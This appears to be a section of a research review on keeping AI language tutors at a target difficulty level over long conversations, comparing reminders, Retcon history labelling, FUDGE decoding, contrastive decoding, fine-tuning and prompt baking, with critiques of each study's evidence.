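*DIAL* (2026) describes a trained form of control that acts on every token, so the signal can't become distant as a system prompt does. The control still weakened over ten turns. Its overall score at turn 10 was 0.75, while a variant trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Distance from the instruction therefore can't fully explain drift. The earlier replies may have worked against the control, or training only on single replies may not have prepared the model for conversations.

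Another version specifies the attribute in a line of text. When this line appeared only in the first turn, the model lost the attribute from the second turn onwards, even with the long-context training. A tutor fine-tuned to follow a level token could have the same problem if the developer supplies the token only once.

A direct test of copying would be to take a drifted conversation, rewrite the tutor's earlier replies at the target level, and see whether the next reply returns to that level. If it does, the old replies were at least partly responsible for the drift. Kogan and colleagues' method also uses the history, by labelling each earlier turn with its level.

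### Following the partner

Li and colleagues found that their chatbots gradually took on each other's instructions. For example, a model told to reply in French might start to sound joyful because its partner's system prompt required joy. This is good evidence that a partner's style can spread through a conversation, although many of the instructions were much more noticeable than a reading level.

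The first model still drifted from its own instruction when Li and colleagues removed the partner's instruction and left the partner to write in its default style. The partner's instruction was therefore not the only cause of drift, though adaptation to the partner's default style could still be part of the reason.

In the Spanish dialogues, the simulated student probably wrote too well for a learner. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students found the students' language uniformly complex, unlike that of real learners. A useful follow-up to the Spanish study would give the student a language level and vary it independently of the tutor's. It would also have to keep the topics the same, which Jin and colleagues' Japanese simulations did not do.

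If partner adaptation is strong, a tutor for beginners will drift more in a simulation with a fluent student than with an actual beginner. If dilution is the main cause, the tutor will drift about the same amount with both.

### Does drift level off?

Drift might continue for as long as the conversation does, or it might settle at some level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles. They measured how far a model's predictions for the next token were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation:

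$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here *q* is the test model's probability for a token *y* at turn *t*, and *p* is the reference model's. The formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If the test model gives "big" and "large" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

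Dongre and colleagues then describe how the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The function *g* is the systematic change, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. In the simplest case, *g*(*D*) = *a* + *bD*. If *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above the equilibrium *D*\* = −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below.

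For example, let *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5, with no noise. Starting from 0, the divergence rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. If a reminder takes 2 off the next value, the sequence continues 1.88, 2.94, 3.47, 3.73, so most of the benefit is gone three turns later. In this model, an occasional reminder helps only temporarily, whereas a correction of 0.5 at every turn would lower the resting level from 4 to 3.

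They also derive an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium. After t turns, the bound is λᵗ times the starting distance, plus (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ). Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a deviation that survives each turn, ε is the largest possible noise, and δ̄ is the average correction. The bound can't be right for strong reminders, because it eventually becomes negative if δ̄ is larger than ε, and a distance can't be negative. The error doesn't affect the experiments, but the bound gives no theoretical support for the claim that reminders work.

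In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They were required to use exactly three bullet points and a formal academic tone, while new instructions pushed them towards a more conversational style. In some runs, the researchers restated the original requirements at turns 3 and 6. To estimate the level at which divergence would settle, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence against its current value.

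| Model | Reminders | Slope *b* | Estimated resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as evidence of a force that pulls each model back towards equilibrium. But noise around a constant would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more typical one. Four of the six slopes are within 0.25 of −1. Under their own model, the slope of −2.44 would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the last and opposite in sign, so the divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling. Each eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to fit, so the slopes are probably very noisy.

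They also report that reminders consistently lowered the resting level, but the level rose for Llama 70B. A second experiment gives better evidence for reminders. Models played customers with fixed goals in simulated conversations about shopping and flights, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12 per cent. A language model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

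Without reminders, the divergence in these conversations stayed within a fairly narrow band. This is reasonable evidence that the models did not move steadily further from GPT-4.1, but weaker evidence that they kept following their instructions, because GPT-4.1 had the same conversation as context and could have drifted with them. If a model and GPT-4.1 both drifted from A1 to B1, for example, the divergence between them might not change.

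### Why nine turns can't settle it

Levelling off and steady decline can look almost identical in a short conversation. Suppose the gap between a tutor's A1 and C1 settings starts at 15 readability points. It could shrink by one point every turn until it reaches zero, or it could level off towards 4 points, covering 13 per cent of the remaining distance each turn.

| Turn | Gap with steady decline | Gap that levels off |
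|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

During the first nine turns, the two gaps differ by at most 0.8 points. If single messages vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap between two averages of 30 messages has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a study the size of Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's would be too small to distinguish the scenarios in those turns. By turn 16, the difference would matter a great deal to a learner, because one tutor's level setting would no longer work, while the other's would have kept about a third of its original range.

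### Longer conversations and newer models

Leins and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models in conversations of 28 turns, half of them written by the model under test. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language models rated the symptoms visible in the latest stretch of conversation on a scale from 0 to 54.

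Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It dropped by about 8 points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points between each later pair. The decline slowed, as in the levelling-off scenario, but hadn't stopped by turn 28. Some of the decline may not be a failure of control, since a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again.

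Repeating the full description of the student three or more times slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. Repeating the full description also seemed to restore the behaviour briefly, as would be expected if distance from the instruction were the only problem. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a repetition and fell by 5.2 across the others, though the second figure includes the steep early drop. Each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply, which could explain why the effect was brief.

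The most effective intervention was an instruction in which another model named the behaviours the student was showing too little or too much. It slowed the later decline by 87 per cent. This suggests that correcting the specific error helps more than restating the original request, although Leins and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in conversations of up to 50 turns. In the simplest condition, the user began with one instruction about style or format, such as a ban on pronouns. Compliance fell by 26 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 per cent. For some models, the software may have dropped the instruction from the context, because it removed the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long. But compliance fell by a similar amount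 in a mixed condition where every active instruction had appeared within the last 15 turns.

When the user replaced the instruction every ten turns, compliance returned to its first-turn level each time, then often fell faster than it had at the start. Simple dilution is hard to reconcile with this pattern. A new instruction at turn 41 is a tiny part of a long context, so if every part of the context had equal weight, compliance should start low and fall only slightly. The recency of the new instruction fits the recovery better, and replies written under the old instructions might explain the faster decline.

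*ComplexIF* (2026), by contrast, reports no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 user turns, and no consistent decline with the number of turns since the user gave an instruction. This is compatible with Canaverde and colleagues' finding if drift is slow. Their average loss, spread evenly over 50 turns, would be about 3 per cent over six turns, which a test could easily miss. The Spanish tutors seem to have drifted faster. Their small size may be part of the reason, but a difficulty level may also be easier to lose gradually than a ban on pronouns, because no single word clearly breaks it.

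## Methods for holding the level over many turns

Leins and colleagues found with simulated students that reminders slow drift but don't stop it. Other methods label the earlier conversation, steer the choice of each word or train the behaviour into the model's weights. Most of these improve control in single replies, but there is much less evidence that they keep a tutor at the target level through a whole conversation. The best of that evidence comes from six students of Japanese.

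### Labelling the conversation so far

A tutor may copy an earlier reply that was too hard, because nothing in an ordinary chat history marks it as a mistake. Retcon, the prompting technique that Kogan and colleagues propose, is designed to correct this. Before each new reply, software scores the earlier turns and rewrites the history so that each one follows an instruction naming the level it actually had. (The name comes from "retconning" in serial fiction, where a writer changes the past of a story.)

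If a tutor should write at A1 but its second question came out at B1, the rewritten prompt would contain the following instructions and replies, with the learner's messages still between them.

| Instruction in the prompt | Tutor's text after it |
|---|---|
| Reply at exactly A1. | What did you eat today? |
| Reply at exactly B1. | That sounds delicious! Who usually does the cooking in your family? |
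| Reply at exactly A1. | (the model writes this one) |

The question that was too hard is now correctly labelled B1, so copying it would no longer appear to meet the request for A1.

Retcon also yields far more examples than a standard few-shot prompt, where each example conversation ends in a single labelled reply. If there are *x* example conversations with lengths *k*₁ to *k*ₓ, and the model is about to write turn *k* of the current conversation, labelling every turn gives

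$$\text{labelled examples} = \sum_{n=1}^{x} k_n + k - 1$$

Labelling every turn in three 20-turn example conversations, plus the 10 turns before a reply due at turn 11, gives 70 labelled examples instead of 3. Kogan and colleagues labelled only every other turn in their experiment, which roughly halves the number.

They wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns each, took examples from ten and tested on the other ten. Gemini Pro 1.1, an older Google model, wrote the next turn at each of the six CEFR levels, after every number of earlier turns from 0 to 20. Two attempts at each combination of conversation, length and level produced 2,520 replies for each version of the prompt.

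| Prompt | Examples provided | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | 1.621 |
| Retcon | None | 0.821 |
| Few-shot, largest number of examples | 100 | 0.700 |
| Few-shot, best result | 8 | 0.659 |
| Retcon, best result | 4 conversations | 0.544 |

Labelling the current conversation halved the error without any hand-written examples. This is probably the most useful result in the paper for most developers, since a scorer may be easier to get than a set of model conversations. The gain over the best few-shot prompt was smaller, at 17 per cent, and both figures are the best of more than ten settings.

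The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. Retcon with eight example conversations, which contain 80 to 100 labelled turns, had an error of 0.56, compared with 0.70 for the few-shot prompt with 100 examples. However, those 100 examples were the same ten conversations cut off at different points, so they overlapped a lot. Kogan and colleagues suggest that packing the examples closely together and placing them near the final instruction may also help, but they haven't tested these explanations separately.

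A reply can hit the target level and still be a poor reply. In one test conversation, two people have no matches for their campfire, and one objects that the walk back to the car would take until after dark. Asked for A1, the Retcon model replied "Dark?", which matched the target score of 1.0 exactly. Asked for A2, it replied "Not good.", which was nearly a level too easy. A learner would struggle to continue the conversation from either reply, but the experiment didn't measure how easy replies were to continue from.

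It is also a better test of changing level on request than of holding one. The hand-written histories deliberately mix levels, with both very easy turns and lines such as "Designate one and endure perpetually." A tutor that had stayed at A1 for 20 turns would have a much more uniform history. That might help, because every example would be at the target level, or it might hurt, because the model would have nothing to contrast A1 with.

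In principle, Retcon should improve as a conversation gets longer, the opposite of drift, because every turn adds an example. But Kogan and colleagues pool the errors over all 21 history lengths, so their figures don't show whether this happens. They tested one model on one task and used the same scorer to label the history and grade the reply, which probably inflates Retcon's results more than those of zero-shot prompting.

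### Steering the choice of words

Retcon changes the model's input but leaves the choice of words to the model. Jin and colleagues compared their two prompts for a Japanese tutor, one short and one detailed, with two methods that intervene in the output.

The simpler method is a form of best-of-N sampling. The model writes five replies, and software estimates the Token Miss Rate of each, which is the share of words above the learner's level. The software sends the reply with the lowest rate, or the shorter one if two tie. This can't help when all five replies are too hard, which becomes more likely if the conversation has already drifted above the learner's level.

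The other method, FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), works inside the reply. At each step, a small classifier takes the text so far, adds each candidate for the next token in turn, and estimates how likely the finished sentence is to be at the target level. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If ℓ is the target level, then

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \ell) \;\propto\; p(\ell \mid x_{\le i})\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

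The last factor is the language model's ordinary probability for the token, and the one before it comes from the classifier. Jin and colleagues combine the two using logits, the raw scores that software converts into probabilities:

$$\text{combined score} = \lambda c + (1-\lambda) z$$

Here *z* is the language model's score for a token, *c* is the classifier's, and λ sets the strength of the control. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its combined score.

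Suppose a tutor has written "The soup was", and the language model gives "exquisite" a score of 3 and "good" a score of 2. Without control, "exquisite" is 2.7 times as likely as "good". The classifier, set to the beginner level, gives "exquisite" −1 and "good" 2. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are 1 and 2, so "good" is 2.7 times as likely. With λ = 0.8, they are −0.2 and 2, and "good" is nine times as likely.

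A high λ also weakens the language model's influence on which token is chosen. At 0.8, the model's scores shrink to a fifth of their original size, so a score difference that made one token 150 times as likely as another now makes it less than three times as likely. This could easily produce nonsense, so Jin and colleagues consider only the model's 50 highest-scoring tokens at each step. Fluency still fell sharply when λ exceeded 0.9.

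The classifier was trained on web sentences labelled with the five Japanese levels. The training data paired every possible beginning of each sentence with the level of the whole sentence. Sentences at the hardest level far outnumbered the rest, so each level was cut to about 37,000 sentences. Training took 15.5 hours on one graphics processor and did not change the tutor's own model, Qwen2.5 72B.

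The table gives the results for that model from 75 simulated conversations per method, spread evenly over the five tutor levels.

| Method | Token Miss Rate | Control error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 15.7% | 2.19 | 104 |
| Detailed prompt | 14.4% | 1.89 | 128 |
| Best of five | 14.7% | 2.19 | 107 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.8 | 13.3% | 1.89 | 76 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.9 | 11.9% | 1.78 | 74 |

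At its strongest setting, FUDGE does best on both measures, but none of the methods has a low control error. A tutor that always wrote at the middle of the five levels would have an average error of 2.0, which is lower than the short prompt's error and not much higher than FUDGE's. Mistakes by the scorer may account for part of the measured error, but the simulations still give little evidence that any of these tutors could reliably write at five distinct levels.

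### Six learners of Japanese

The trial with students is more encouraging. The six students, most of them beginners taking courses at the University of Pennsylvania, spoke with all four tutors for six turns each and marked unknown words as they went. They heard the replies and could read them on a screen. Jin and colleagues hid which tutor was which, shuffled the order and set FUDGE's λ to 0.8.

| Method | Replies understood | Words marked as unknown | Control error | Naturalness, out of 10 |
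|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 2.52 | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 1.44 | 6.50 |
| Best of five | 58.3% | 12.1% | 2.19 | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 2.03 | 7.33 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the short prompt, from 39.4 to 83.3 per cent of replies understood. A developer who cares about beginners would write something closer to the detailed prompt, and the gain over that prompt is 25 percentage points, or 30 replies understood out of 36 instead of 21. (The short prompt's 39.4 per cent matches 13 replies out of 33, so three of its ratings seem to be missing.) With six students, one person who found a topic difficult could change these figures a lot.

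The detailed prompt had by far the lowest control error. The students' reports should count for more than an automatic scorer, because the aim was for the students to understand the text. But the students didn't prefer FUDGE in every respect, since they rated their comfort at 8.00 out of 10 with the detailed prompt and 6.83 with FUDGE.

In Jin and colleagues' turn-by-turn results, the prompted tutors used more unknown words as the conversation went on, while FUDGE's rate stayed low with no meaningful rise. This is the most direct evidence that any method can hold a difficulty level with real learners, but it is fragile. Each turn's result averages at most six replies, so one misunderstood reply moves the share understood by 17 percentage points, and the conversations were only six turns long.

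FUDGE should resist drift because its classifier was trained on single sentences, so its preference for easy words shouldn't weaken as a conversation gets longer. But the language model's scores depend on the conversation history. If earlier replies have become harder, the model will score difficult words higher relative to easy ones, and the same λ may no longer be enough to offset the difference. A developer could raise λ during the conversation, though this would make the text somewhat less fluent.

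FUDGE also needs the language model's scores for many candidate tokens at every step. Jin and colleagues could therefore run it on Qwen, whose weights are public, but not on GPT-4. They used GPT-4 only for the prompts and the best-of-five method.

### Turning up the system prompt

A developer can get a similar kind of control without training a classifier. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difference between the two sets of scores is what the developer's prompt contributes, and their method, a form of contrastive decoding, exaggerates it:

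$$z = z_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}}) = z_{\text{def}} + (1+\alpha)(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}})$$

With α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and with α = 1 the prompt's contribution doubles.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on five open-weight models that had to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and measured how far the text's Flesch–Kincaid grade was from the target. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average miss fell from 3.36 grades to 1.78 at α = 2. The researchers describe the effect of their method as a reduction of nearly 50 per cent, which matches only this result, the best of the five. The other four models improved by 10 to 25 per cent at the same setting, and Qwen2.5 32B did slightly worse at α = 2 than at α = 1.

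These figures are for single replies. If the prompt's contribution halved over a long conversation, α = 1 would restore it exactly under the second form of the equation. The difference between prompts inside Xiang's small models fell to a quarter when the text became ten times as long, and restoring a contribution that had shrunk that much would take α = 3. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1, because higher values damage other abilities. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a strong mathematics student, its accuracy fell from 83.5 per cent to 65.5 per cent at α = 2.

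A setting strong enough for turn 30 could be too strong for turn 1, so a developer would probably have to increase it gradually. Each reply also takes about twice as much computing, though that may still be cheaper than fine-tuning for a small service.

### Does fine-tuned control last?

Fine-tuned tutors can still drift from the target level over a long conversation, even though their weights stay the same. Most take the target level from the prompt, and the rest of the context can pull their replies away from it. Many have also been trained only on single replies. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on only one reply per conversation.

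Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, built a system that updates the target level during a conversation. Its ontology, a set of formal definitions that software can reason with, defines each CEFR level by rules about features such as word length, readability scores and variety of vocabulary. A program uses these rules to find the level of the user's messages and chooses a level for the reply. The researchers fine-tuned seven small models on sentences with their level in brackets at both ends, so that the opening label could control the level of the text.

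Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from the target for all seven models. This distance ranged from 1.65 to 2.42 levels before training, with the level explained in the prompt, and from 1.22 to 1.77 afterwards. But four of the seven fine-tuned models still did worse than a model that always writes at B1, which would miss by 1.5 levels on average if the six levels came up equally often. The same rules labelled the training sentences and graded the output, which should have made the test easier.

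Gendron and colleagues give one example of a whole conversation. The user asks "What is machine learning?", which the rules classify as A1, and the model is asked to respond at A1. Its answer, about "a subset of artificial intelligence", is at C2. They present the example to illustrate how the system works, not to test it, but it gives little reason to think the control would hold.

The rule for choosing the level could cause drift on its own. The system uses the highest level the user has shown so far and never lowers it. Gendron and colleagues reason that people can understand language at any level they can produce. But the classifier behind the rules was right only 66 per cent of the time. If it overrated one beginner's message in ten, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 messages would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The tutor would then stay too hard for the rest of the conversation,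 even if the model followed every request. Using the average of the last few messages would be safer.

In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used imitation and then reinforcement learning to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as an English tutor that chooses suitable teaching moves, such as giving a hint instead of the answer. On 78 situations from real lessons, its score for the next reply rose from 0.629 to 0.832, above every larger model they tested. The model that judged this test had also supplied the training reward, so the learners' ratings are more convincing. Fifty people held conversations of at least five learner turns and rated the trained tutor 5.54 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for the same model before training and 5.47 for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

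This is decent evidence that a small trained tutor can remain useful for a short conversation, but Yang and colleagues didn't score language level. The learners also rated each conversation only once, at the end, so a tutor that started well and got worse could receive the same rating as a consistent one.

### Training a prompt into the weights

If drift happens because the system prompt becomes a small part of a long context, a developer could try to do without the prompt. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, train a model to behave as if a prompt were there. In symbols, they look for new weights

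$$\theta_u = \underset{\theta'}{\arg\min}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid u)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta'}(\cdot)\big)$$

where *u* is the prompt, θ the original weights and *D*_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, the original model answers a set of questions with the prompt in place. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights until the model makes the same predictions without the prompt. This can take as little as five minutes.

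The method needs no labelled examples, but it copies the prompted model's faults. If a request for A2 usually produces B1, the baked model will usually write at B1 too. The training answers are replies to single questions, though, so the method copies the prompted model at its best, before its level has drifted.

Bhargava and colleagues ran baked models through Li and colleagues' drift test for system prompts such as "Always reply in French". The baked models' scores stayed nearly constant through the dialogue, while the prompted model's declined. This supports the idea that a prompt's fading influence causes much of the drift. But the test measures whether a model keeps following an instruction or acting out a persona, and a reading level may not last equally well.

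Another of their experiments comes closer to numerical control. They baked in an instruction to always be sad and measured the tone of the replies during training. Negativity rose smoothly from the model's default to the prompted level, so stopping early produced a moderately sad model. A developer might be able to set intermediate levels of difficulty in the same way, but each level would need its own set of added weights, and a tutor would have to switch between them whenever a learner progressed.

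In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small models to take on 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. A larger model wrote replies with a description of the persona in its prompt, and they trained each small model to prefer those replies to its own ordinary ones. They then had each small model generate 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and trained it on those too.

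Their only multi-turn test is relevant to whether models copy earlier replies. The original, untrained model first answered a question in its usual style. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Model | After the first stage | After both stages |
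|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A reply in the wrong style pulled the models back towards their default, especially after the first stage alone, but the full training made them much more resistant. The long conversations in the second stage may be the reason, but they came with a lot of other new training text, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test a model given the persona in a system prompt, so it doesn't show that trained models resist such a reply better than prompted ones.

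### Level, persona and instructions

These studies measure different things at different points in a conversation.

| Study | Method | What the researchers scored | When they scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan | Prompting | Readability and length | Every turn, for nine turns |
| Jin and colleagues | Prompting, best of five, FUDGE | Unknown words and understanding | Every turn, for six turns |
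| Kogan and colleagues | Prompting, including Retcon | CEFR level | One reply after 0 to 20 fixed turns |
| Dong and colleagues | Contrastive decoding | School grade | Single replies |
| Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Eleven features of difficulty | One reply per conversation |
| Gendron and colleagues | Fine-tuning | CEFR level | Single replies |
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Teaching quality | The next reply, and whole conversations |
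| Bhargava and colleagues | Prompt trained into the weights | Persona and instruction following | Throughout a dialogue |
| Maiya and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Persona | The second reply |

Only the Spanish and Japanese studies score difficulty at every turn, and neither includes a fine-tuned tutor. The studies that test fine-tuned models in later turns measure persona or compliance, which are poor substitutes for a numerical level. A tutor could move from A1 to A2 by turn 10 and to B1 by turn 20 and still pass a test of whether it was "using simple language". A classifier that chooses among 11 personas can still label a reply sarcastic when it is only half as sarcastic as the first.

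Training data may matter more than whether the control is in the prompt or the weights. In *DIAL*, a trained control weakened over ten turns, but it held up when training included long contexts. Maiya and colleagues' models became more resistant after a training stage that included ten-turn conversations. Both results concern attributes other than reading level, but they suggest that a developer who fine-tunes a tutor should train it on whole conversations, including some in which one reply is too hard and the next returns to the target.
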